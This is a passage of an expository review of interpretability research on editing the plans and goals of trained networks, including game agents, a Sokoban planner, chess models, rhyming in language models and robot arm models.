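A task vector can change every weight in a model. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) asked how few of those changes a model needs. They call copying some weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one "grafting", and finding a small sufficient set "skill localization". In a language model fine-tuned separately on 13 tasks, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 per cent, recovered at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy. That figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes accuracy that guessing would also achieve. On one task, judging whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 84.7 per cent. Guessing would get about 50 per cent, so the graft kept about 91 per cent of the advantage over guessing.

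Two findings by Panigrahi and colleagues are relevant to Bush's experiment. Choosing the weights that had changed most worked poorly for very small sets, so they trained a mask, a yes-or-no choice for each weight, to find a better set. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a common method for computing weight updates, no small set worked well until they added a penalty on the total change in the weights.

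### Transplanting goals into the survival agent

Bush fine-tuned the survival agent separately on 12 rewards, for 50 million steps each. Every reward was for only one kind of action.

| New reward | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|
| Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Making torches | Wood and coal, at a crafting table |
| Making arrows | Wood and stone, at a crafting table |
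| Gathering wood | Nothing |
| Gathering stone | A wooden pickaxe |
| Gathering coal or iron | A stone pickaxe |
| Placing stone on water or lava | Stone, and a route to the water or lava |

During this training, a heavy penalty discouraged changes to the weights. In simplified form, the agent maximised

reward − λ × (sum of the absolute changes in all weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1. Moving one weight by 0.01 then costs 0.001, so the move pays if it adds 0.005 to the reward but not if it adds 0.0002. Weights that would help only slightly stay where they were. A penalty on the squared change would charge just 0.00001 for the same move, and nearly every weight would shift a little.

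Bush then ranked the weights by how much fine-tuning had changed them and copied the top ones into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, made the original agent do as well as the fine-tuned agent on the new reward, averaged over 1,000 playthroughs. In Bush's example playthroughs, agents with 50,000 copied weights make torches, build across water or kill cows.

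The same edit worked across newly generated worlds, whereas the cheese vector in the maze network was tied to one position.

Still, matching the fine-tuned agent shows only that the copied weights carried over what fine-tuning had taught. Suppose the original agent kills 3 cows in a playthrough, the fine-tuned agent kills 6, and an expert could kill 30. A transplant that reaches 6 counts as a complete success. The penalty on large changes may well have held the fine-tuned agent back, and it probably helped concentrate the useful changes in few weights. Bush's figures therefore describe how small the change can be when training favors small changes.

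### Overlap between goals, and two goals at once

If the copied weights are specific to particular goals, fine-tuning twice for the same goal should change many of the same weights. Bush repeated the fine-tuning for each reward five times, with different random worlds, and compared the 25,000 weights (0.5 per cent) that changed most in each run. A large share of them were among the most changed in all five runs. By chance, the expected number of such weights is 5,000,000 × 0.005⁵, or about 0.00002.

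Chance is a weak baseline, however, because some weights may change easily whatever the goal. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in language models. They compared two training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. One run changed 59 per cent of the weights that the other changed, against 23 per cent expected by chance.

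Overlap between different goals is therefore the better comparison, and Bush measured that too. It varied between pairs of goals, and was large for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, as one would expect of tasks that need the same skills. If fine-tuning had only picked out easily changed weights, the overlap should have been about the same for every pair.

Bush also copied the weights for two goals into the agent at once, averaging any weights that appeared in both sets. The agent mostly pursued both goals. He measured how much of the gain on one goal remained when he added the other. For example, if the agent kills 2 cows originally, 12 with the cow weights, and 10 with both the cow and coal weights, then 8 of the 10 extra kills remain, or 80 per cent.

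Panigrahi and colleagues had found something similar in a language model fine-tuned on eight tasks together. Copying the weights for a group of tasks kept around 70 per cent of the accuracy gained on those tasks, and 10 more training steps raised this to about 80 per cent.

### Why Bush reads the result as reflexes

Bush thinks the transplant more likely strengthened reflexes than retargeted a search, even though the edited agent pursues new goals. Suppose the agent has learned a rule like "if there is coal nearby and you have the right pickaxe, mine it", alongside similar rules for wood, cows and water, and the strongest rule that applies determines its action. Fine-tuning on coal could strengthen the coal rule. The agent would then mine coal whenever it could, without comparing any plans.

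The different goals also seem to use different weights. If a program searches for a route to whichever square is stored in its target variable, edits for two targets change the same variable, and the later edit replaces the earlier one. In Bush's agent, the effects of the edits mostly added together, as one would expect if each edit strengthened a separate rule. This is not conclusive, because a search could also aim for the sum of two rewards. But Bush found no common set of goal weights that could be changed to give the agent any chosen goal.

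Making torches takes wood, a crafting table, two pickaxes, stone and coal, but the agent may not have planned these steps, because the ordinary game had rewarded them too and the agent already had practice at going through them. Long chains of actions can come from reflexes if finishing each step creates the situation that triggers the next. A better test would be a goal that requires departing from the usual sequence, such as reaching a distant cave before nightfall without making any tools. An agent with only its old reflexes would probably stop to make a pickaxe.

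Bush did not run a test of this kind and calls the results on the weights inconclusive. These results are weak evidence about what a stronger agent would learn, since one that had mastered the lower floors might have needed to plan more. An earlier study by Bush and colleagues, on a puzzle game, suggests that training can produce planning in a small network.

All 12 rewards were for things the agent had reason to do in its original training. Ten were for tasks that the game rewards the first time, and the other two were for placing stone on water or lava, which helps the agent get around. So even if the transplant did redirect a search, it doesn't answer Shah's objection that heuristics serve only the old target, because the agent already had heuristics for goals like hunting cows and mining coal. It would probably need new ones to earn a reward for fencing cows in with stone or leaving every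 tree standing, and nobody knows whether 50,000 weights could hold them.

Bush finds it unclear how the method could produce arbitrary goals. He suggests that this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have picked up almost every kind of goal from their training text. That is possible, but a model can learn about a goal from text without having weights that make it pursue that goal.

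### A small edit that was expensive to find

The transplant changed as little as 0.01 per cent of the weights, but Bush needed fine-tuning to find which weights to copy and what values to give them. Fine-tuning took 50 million steps per goal, which is 5 per cent of the original training and about 116 days of play at a human pace. The total for all 12 goals was 600 million steps. The transplant had no practical benefit, because anyone who has the fine-tuned agent can simply use it.

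The edit is also small only compared with the whole network. In the grid program from the first section, naming a new target takes about 4.6 bits. Specifying which 500 of 5 million weights to change takes about 7,400 bits, and their new values take another 16,000 at 32 bits each. A cleverer description might be shorter, but nobody can work out the 500 weights and their new values by inspecting the agent, the way someone using the grid program can read the new target off a map.

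Bush's edit comes from training on a reward, so people who hope to aim AI systems this way would also face the risk that Wentworth wanted to avoid. The edit took only 5 per cent as much training as the original network, which is little reassurance to people who worry that harmless networks could acquire goals.

Such edits would take less compute if the weights could be found without first fine-tuning the whole model. Panigrahi and colleagues retrained their model from its original state, updating only the small set of weights, and it did almost as well as after full fine-tuning. But they had found that set by fine-tuning the whole model, and they left open whether anyone could find it from the original model alone.

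Two years later, Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights across ten language models and seven algorithms, even without a penalty. Training only those weights in a second run produced a nearly identical model, but these researchers too could identify the weights only after a full run. They suspect that few weights change because the model trains on text much like what it already writes. If the same holds for game agents, the agent needed only a small edit to hunt cows partly because it already hunted them.

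Most later work has improved the edits but still requires training. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) directly penalises the number of selected weights. Its combined models were better than those from the method of Panigrahi and colleagues on image tasks and similar on language tasks. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) changes the fine-tuning so that the resulting task vectors are easier to add and subtract.

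Some evidence suggests that finding an edit could take less training. According to *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), the first few steps of fine-tuning can form a usable task vector. In an earlier experiment with a small agent, *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post*, a researcher looked for the weights that carry the goal by alternating between a "purple" and a "blue" reward and saving the network before each switch. Each phase needed only 15 rounds of collecting experience and updating the network. But this agent had trained on both rewards repeatedly, and an agent new to a reward might need far longer.

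Another way to reduce training is to reuse existing edits. Ilharco and colleagues used no labelled Yelp reviews to build a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive. They took the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, added a vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracted one for predicting Amazon text. A medium-sized model edited this way was 93.0 per cent accurate, compared with 92.3 per cent for a model trained only on labelled Amazon reviews and 93.4 per cent for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

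*PoEM* (2026) applies a related idea to rewards. It starts with several copies of a model, each trained on a different reward with a penalty for straying from the original, and combines their output probabilities to predict what training on a new reward would produce. If training on one reward doubles an answer's probability relative to the other answers, and training on another triples it, then training on the sum of the two rewards should make it six times as high. No further training is needed if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the method includes a check for this. For the survival agent, a reward for both cows and coal might pass the check, but a reward for fencing cows in probably would not.

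## A puzzle-solving network that plans, and what can be edited in its plans

The survival agent seems to act mostly on reflex, but an earlier network that Bush studied does plan. It plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no built-in planning module. Researchers can now read its plans, explain roughly how it builds them, and rewrite them. But Bush says in *Searching for Goals*, without giving a reason, that the puzzle makes retargeting infeasible.

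### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a room onto target squares. Walking into a box moves it one square in the same direction if the next square is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 room. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

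Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The network is convolutional, has a memory, and runs its three layers three times, or for three "ticks", before each move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation, which the maze network cannot do. "Model-free" means that it learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game's rules or a built-in procedure for simulating moves.

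Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans because it solved levels with more boxes than it had trained on, and solved more levels if it had to stand still for a few steps before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six such "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. This behaviour alone did not prove that the network plans. A stored table of moves would gain nothing from standing still, but a complicated set of heuristics that takes several steps to settle might.

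### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the plan inside the network. They trained the probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe read only the activations at that square's position, and it did far better than probes that read the picture. In the survival agent, probes on the activations had not shown this advantage. Taufeeque and colleagues' probes could predict a box's movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

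The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to target squares. Several routes often grow at once over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares. In some levels the first route is short but impossible, because the box would block a corridor that the agent still needs. A few ticks later the arrows show a longer route that works.

Handmade levels tested whether the network needs more time to look further ahead. In each level, a box stands beside a target square at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target square at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target too early blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. This is what one would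 expect if it traces a route back from the far end a few squares at a time.

Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the network was playing, which tests for search more directly than redirecting the network on familiar layouts. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network formed another route around it. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the network switched to the shorter route in some levels and kept the old one in others. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often the network adapts.

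According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network also sometimes gains extra time to plan by walking in a circle before a push it could not undo, and its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and three colleagues from that study then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network has 96 channels across its three layers. In 20 of them, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction, so one channel might represent pushes to the right and another pushes down. Ten more do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls all 59 of these "path channels". Erasing what they carried over from the previous step reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared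 with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

The weights between these channels explain how the arrows spread. The first layers detect the colours of boxes and target squares and place a few arrows beside them. Plan extension kernels, which are 3 by 3 grids of weights, then copy each arrow to the neighbouring square ahead or behind. The kernels that change an arrow's direction are weaker, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

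Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels spread these values back along the route, weakening its arrows until another route can replace it. Where arrows for two directions share a square, each subtracts from the other, and the stronger one remains.

A 5 by 5 room shows these steps in a simplified form. As on the earlier grid, (1,1) is the bottom-left square. The box is at (2,4), the target is at (4,2), and there is a wall at (3,3). Because of the wall, the box has only two shortest routes, either right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice.

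| | "Right" arrows | "Down" arrows |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (2,4), (3,2) | (2,4), (4,3) |
| After one round of extension | (2,4), (3,4), (2,2), (3,2) | (2,4), (2,3), (4,4), (4,3) |

The arrows at (2,4) start from the box, and the arrows at (3,2) and (4,3) lead into the target square. One round copies the box's arrows forwards and the target square's arrows backwards, which completes both routes. The kernels would also push arrows past the box and the target square, but negative values there cancel them.

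The box's square now has arrows in two directions. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and that in each round an arrow's new strength is 1.5 times its old strength minus the other's old strength, with a minimum of zero. After one round the strengths are 0.4 and 0.15, and after two they are 0.45 and 0, so the box will go down first.

If there were also a wall at (2,2), the "down" channel would get a negative value there. That negative value would spread up to (2,3) and then to the box, weakening "down" until "right" was stronger. Like the numbering program for the empty grid, this program never has to list complete routes.

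The real network is more complicated. It has separate channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, so that two boxes can pass through the same square at different times. The team cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. But four other copies that the team trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels.

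### Whether this counts as search

Taufeeque and colleagues define search strictly, as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and selecting the one with the highest value. In 2024 they could not find such values in the network. The benefit of thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions A\* would visit. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

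The 2025 paper makes stronger claims. It interprets the strength of an arrow as a rough estimate of how good the corresponding push is, because target squares strengthen arrows and obstacles weaken them. It calls the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself optimises for a goal.

The network does search in the looser sense that matters for retargeting. It represents competing routes at the same time and keeps the one that connects a box to a target square.

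However, the network compares routes crudely. The team put two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its arrows were stronger when they reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes because they connect first, whereas its training penalized every step. This is a small, harmless difference between what the network selects for and what training rewarded.

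### Editing the plan

If the path arrows control the agent, rewriting them should change where it goes. Bush and colleagues tested this in 200 handmade levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route. At the start of the long route, they also added the vector for the correct direction until the agent had taken it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

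Other tests edited single pushes in ordinary levels, so the rates in this table measure somewhat different things.

| Edit | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: the agent's path, final layer | Level solved by the long path | 98.8% |
| Bush and colleagues: a box's route, final layer | Level solved by the long route | 80.6% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: one push, using a probe | The box moves in any of the other directions that is safe | 82.5% |
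| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*: one push, using the channels | The agent takes any chosen alternative action | 86.3% |

Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8 per cent of the levels with two paths for the agent and 4.1 per cent of those with two routes for a box. The single-push edits by Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in only 49.3 per cent of all attempts. Many failed because the push would have left a box stuck, and the network avoided it despite the edit. Editing four other channels, which hold only the next action, worked 99.7 per cent of the time, but this does little more than choose the network's next move for it.

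Writing a plan into the network can also help it solve levels. Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor levels, none of which the network solved without thinking steps. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

These edits changed the network's route, but none gave it a new target. In the 200 box levels, the agent pushed the last box the long way round, but still onto a target square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that once they stopped writing an inferior plan into the network, it usually worked out a better one and followed that.

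### Editing the map and the target

Adding a wall to the level changes the map the network plans on but not its target. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a similar change made inside the network. In a 20 by 20 level where a route ran into a wall, the experiment made the negative values at the wall positive. The arrows then continued through the wall, and the network never found the open route.

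The researchers repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which a planned arrow had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit kept the arrow from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant pushes and 48.9 per cent in the channels for imminent pushes. An operator could use false walls or false gaps to send boxes along particular routes, but every route would still end at a target square.

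The experiment closest to editing the target used a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained to predict the next target. Editing the activations with this probe had the intended effect only 4.6 per cent of the time on average, and 13.2 per cent in the best case. The low rate may be due more to the probe than to the network, because the probe was much less accurate than those for box movements (an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 54 against 86). The activations elsewhere on the board also still reflected the old plan. Even a perfect edit of this kind would only change which target square the agent fills next, because it has to fill all four.

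The network has eight channels that mainly mark target squares. Mini and colleagues wrote false cheese into the maze network, but nobody seems to have tried writing a false target square into these channels. Given the mechanism, arrows would probably spread back from the false square until they met a box. That would be a stronger result than the maze one, because researchers could watch the route form. But the edit would still change the network's perception rather than its goal, since the network would be pushing boxes onto what it registers as target squares.

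### Scaling weights so that plans travel farther

A small change to the weights can also improve the search without changing its goal. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. On much larger boards, the arrows fade after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends of a long route never meet. The researchers also had to replace the network's last layers, which only accept boards of the original size, with a small probe that picks the next action.

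Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 made the arrows last longer. The scaled network solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 for the original. In another level, where a route has to back out of a dead end, the original solved the 20 by 20 version but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40, while the scaled network solved the 40 by 40 version.

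The useful range of scaling factors is narrow. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop and that 1.2 worked. A simple example shows why a larger factor can fail. Suppose an arrow keeps 80 per cent of its strength each time the kernels copy it, which leaves about 3.5 per cent after 15 squares. Scaling by 1.2 lets it keep 96 per cent per square, or 54 per cent after 15 squares. Scaling by 1.4 would make it grow by 12 per cent with every square, and the arrows of bad routes would grow too, so the network could no longer drop them.

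The researchers found this edit by understanding the network, without fine-tuning it, whereas Bush's transplant in the survival agent needed 50 million steps of further training per goal. So understanding a learned search well can reduce the training needed to find a small edit, at least when the edit strengthens something the search already does.

### Why the puzzle makes retargeting infeasible

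Bush's remark makes sense if we distinguish the location of a target square from the goal of filling it. The location is already an input, since every new level puts the target squares somewhere else and the network plans routes to them. In this limited sense, its search takes a target, as Wentworth expected, and we can redirect it by changing the picture.

The goal of pushing boxes onto target squares, by contrast, was the same in all 900,000 training levels. Training therefore didn't require the network to store the goal in an adjustable form, and it appears to be built into the weights that start routes at boxes and target squares. When Bush and colleagues tested the network on levels with no agent, where nothing could move a box, it still formed routes from boxes to target squares, although it later dropped them in some levels.

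Sokoban also has no other goal to switch to. Heist has four objects to fetch, and the survival game rewards 65 achievements. In Sokoban, the four boxes have to fill the four target squares, and the only choices are which box goes where and in what order.

Editing the weights could make the network start its routes from squares of another colour, but this would not be a convincing new goal either. The first layers only multiply and add colour values, so swapping their red and blue weights gives exactly the same activations as swapping red and blue in the picture.

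How the network plans the agent's walking is a related problem for Wentworth's argument. He expects a search to have an adjustable target because it has to solve subproblems. This network does have a subproblem, since the agent must walk to the correct side of a box before pushing it. But it plans that walk in separate channels, with their own extension kernels, instead of reusing its box search. Sharing one search might be more efficient in a larger network with many kinds of subproblem, but this network learned a separate set of weights for each of its two kinds.

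To test retargeting fairly, researchers would need a version of the puzzle in which the goal varies. Each level could have four red and four blue target squares, with a signal in only the first picture showing which colour counts, so the network would have to remember it. Researchers could then run the same level with each signal, find the activations that differ, and overwrite "red" with "blue" halfway through. The edit would have changed the network's goal while preserving its skill if the arrows re-formed towards the blue squares, including in new levels, and the edited network solved about as many levels as one that had seen the blue signal.

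A harder version would use a goal that no signal had specified, such as putting every box in a corner. The kernels that extend routes should still work, because they depend on how boxes move. But the network has also learned to avoid pushes that leave boxes stuck, and a box in a corner is stuck. The general part of the skill could therefore carry over to the new goal while a heuristic that served the old goal blocked it, which is a small example of Shah's worry.

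### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, also shows evidence of planning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network on its own. It is a transformer that takes in one position, keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares and outputs a probability for every legal move. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. Each solution includes the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

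If the network looks ahead, the square where the second move lands should affect its choice of the first. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations on that square with ones from a slightly altered position. In one middle layer, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, replacing the activations on any other square had much less effect. A probe also predicted where the second move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

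Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that it considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this look-ahead varies a lot with the position.

These studies read or disrupt Leela's look-ahead, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to make the network play for something other than winning. Looking ahead in chess requires finding good replies for the opponent, who wants the opposite result, so the network might already contain a way to switch which side it finds good moves for. However, Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply mattered much less than the square of the player's second move, and they are unsure why.

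Even redirecting the look-ahead might not be enough to change the moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to "forget", to find out whether the look-ahead fails there or is overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences about moves, override the look-ahead. An edited Leela could therefore plan for a new result and still play the moves it preferred before.

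## Steering plans and actions in models trained to predict

The maze, Heist, survival and Sokoban agents all learned from a reward. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of existing text, and many robot models learn by copying recorded demonstrations. If such a model works towards a target, the target should come from the context, such as the poem it is continuing or the player whose game it is following. Researchers have tried to change these targets by editing activations, with very uneven results.

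### A rhyme word chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, often plans the last word of a line of rhyming verse before writing the line. They had expected it to improvise, choosing each word because it fits and dealing with the rhyme only at the end. Anthropic trained Haiku further after the text-prediction stage to make it useful in conversation, so we can't infer from this result what prediction alone produces.

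The team read Haiku's activations with a transcoder, which resembles the sparse autoencoders in the Heist study but approximates part of the network's computation. The transcoder had 30 million numbers, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit".

The team gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line-break token between the two, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" feature also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features for comparisons. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku changed both the middle and the end of the line to suit "habit".

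In another test, they suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This edit raised the probability of ending on "green" when they made it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

They then strengthened the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the unedited model wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

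How often Haiku plans its poems is less certain. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successful cases.

This edit resembles Wentworth's proposal more closely than most of the earlier ones, because people chose a new target and the model used its ordinary writing skill to reach it. But the target was the last word of one line, a few words away. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the edit also broke the rhyme the word was meant to complete. In Wentworth's terms, the team changed the target of an inner call of the search but not of the outermost one. Haiku was still completing a couplet, and the next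 poem would start without the edit.

### Whether other models plan their rhymes

A feature for "rabbit" might make words that go with rabbits more likely without the model choosing those words to lead up to "rabbit" at the end of the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore splits planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation inside the model causes it to produce a particular word later on. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word.

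The simplest test used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent the later word "accountant" in some form. The test covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Multiplying the features for the planned word by five made the failing models write "an" much more often, while boosting random features did not help.

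Steering worked less well on couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the features for another poem's rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The largest model rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time without any edit, so 40 per cent is a better result than it sounds.

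The edit also changed the words in the middle of the line. To test whether these words led towards the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the edited lines and let the model finish each one, still steered towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed words had not helped it reach the new ending. The models usually started the second line with little planning and took the rhyme sound from the first line near the end of the second. Occasionally, a feature for a single word such as "night" did shape a short phrase like "in the night".

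Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What's the plan?*. They tested ordinary steering vectors on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhymes, they computed a vector from 85 lines with each ending, scaled it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. When they added the vector at the last word of the first line, most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

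Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to guess the missing word. Every model guessed a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in models of this kind, down to 1 billion weights. The test may have a weakness, though, because a line written after one about moonlight will probably share its subject, which could suggest "bright" or "night" even if the model had planned nothing.

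The rhyme comes from the last word of the first line, so editing that word's activations may make the model behave as if the line had ended in a different sound. The edit would then change the model's perception of the poem, much as the cheese vector mostly hid the cheese. An edit at the line break is a better test of a plan, because the line break has no sound of its own.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared interventions at the last word and at the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They replaced one token's activations at one layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In almost every model, making the swap at the last word redirected the rhyme, while making it at the line break had almost no effect.

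Gemma-3-27B was the exception. Around layer 30, its rhyme stopped depending on the last word and began to depend on the line break. Swapping the line break's activations at layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time. Five attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, seem to carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, since swapping only what they carried redirected 57 per cent of the lines. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, and the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

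In the largest model of each family, linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information, so probes alone would have been misleading. In the other models, the information may have been there because the models attend to recent words anyway.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported a planning site like Haiku's in two small models. A July 2026 correction explains that this site was the last token of the prompt, directly before the missing rhyme word, and that edits at the line break have no effect in these models. In the worked example, an edit at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46 per cent, but the rest of the line is already written by then, so there is nothing left to plan.

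| Model | Edited token | How often the new ending appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Line break | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Line break | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (Ma and Rui) | Line break | Almost never |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (Jacopin) | Line break | No effect |
| Qwen-3 8B and 14B (Hanna and Ameisen) | End of the first line | About 40% |
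| Most of 23 models (Maar and colleagues) | Last word of the first line | About as often as the model normally rhymes |

Size alone does not explain the differences, because the 70-billion-weight Llama model does not use the line break and a Gemma model less than half its size does. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might be rare in predictors partly because the text supplies the correct "an" during ordinary training, even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue a sentence it prepared badly. A model that trains by reinforcement learning on its own writing does have to continue such sentences, and may face more pressure to plan. Haiku's additional training might therefore be part of the reason it plans, though nobody has compared it with a version that only learned to predict.

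### A chess model that plays like a stronger player

The chess model in Karvonen's (2024) *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* is closer to a pure predictor. It learned to predict the next character in written records of online games, with no reward for winning. Estimating a player's skill makes their next move easier to predict, and Karvonen found a direction in the model's activations that separates strong players' games from weak players' games.

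Karvonen then had the model play against the chess program Stockfish. The model won more often when this skill direction was added to its activations and less often when it was subtracted. The largest gain, to 2.6 times the original win rate, came in games that began with random moves. This makes sense for a model trained to predict moves, because random openings look like the work of bad players. The model therefore predicts that bad moves will follow, and adding the direction counteracts that evidence.

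Karvonen's edit raised the model's estimate of the imitated player's skill, and strong players win more games. The player's goal stayed the same. Subtracting the direction makes the model imitate a weaker player, who is still trying to win. If the edit had reversed the goal, the model would have used its skill to lose, for example by moving its own king towards checkmate.

The skill edit lasts longer than the rhyme edit, but only because someone applies it at every move. To tell whether the model is imitating players or trying to win, one could test it on a game in which a strong player is deliberately losing to a friend and the moves so far make this obvious. With the skill direction added, a predictor should go on losing, perhaps more cleverly, whereas a model that pursued victory would start playing to win, and its predictions would become worse.

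The experiment also showed that the predictor could already choose better moves than it usually did, and that a simple addition was enough to make it choose them. Wentworth's plan depends on this kind of unused skill, but the skill here served the old target, so the experiment does not resolve Shah's worry about skill at new targets.

### Robot arms that move lower or slower

Vision-language-action models are robot models that are first trained on pictures and text. Developers then train them to imitate recorded robot movements, so that they turn camera images and an instruction such as "place penguin in basket" into arm movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) asked whether concepts from the first stage, such as "slow", still affect what the arm does.

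They looked at layers whose output is a sum:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Each w is a fixed list of weights, and each a is an activation that depends on the input. A list w can be translated into the words it makes more likely, so researchers can search for lists that favour "slow", "slowly" and "slowest". Häon and colleagues chose a small group of these lists and set their activations to a constant, leaving the others unchanged. They needed no new training data to find the edit.

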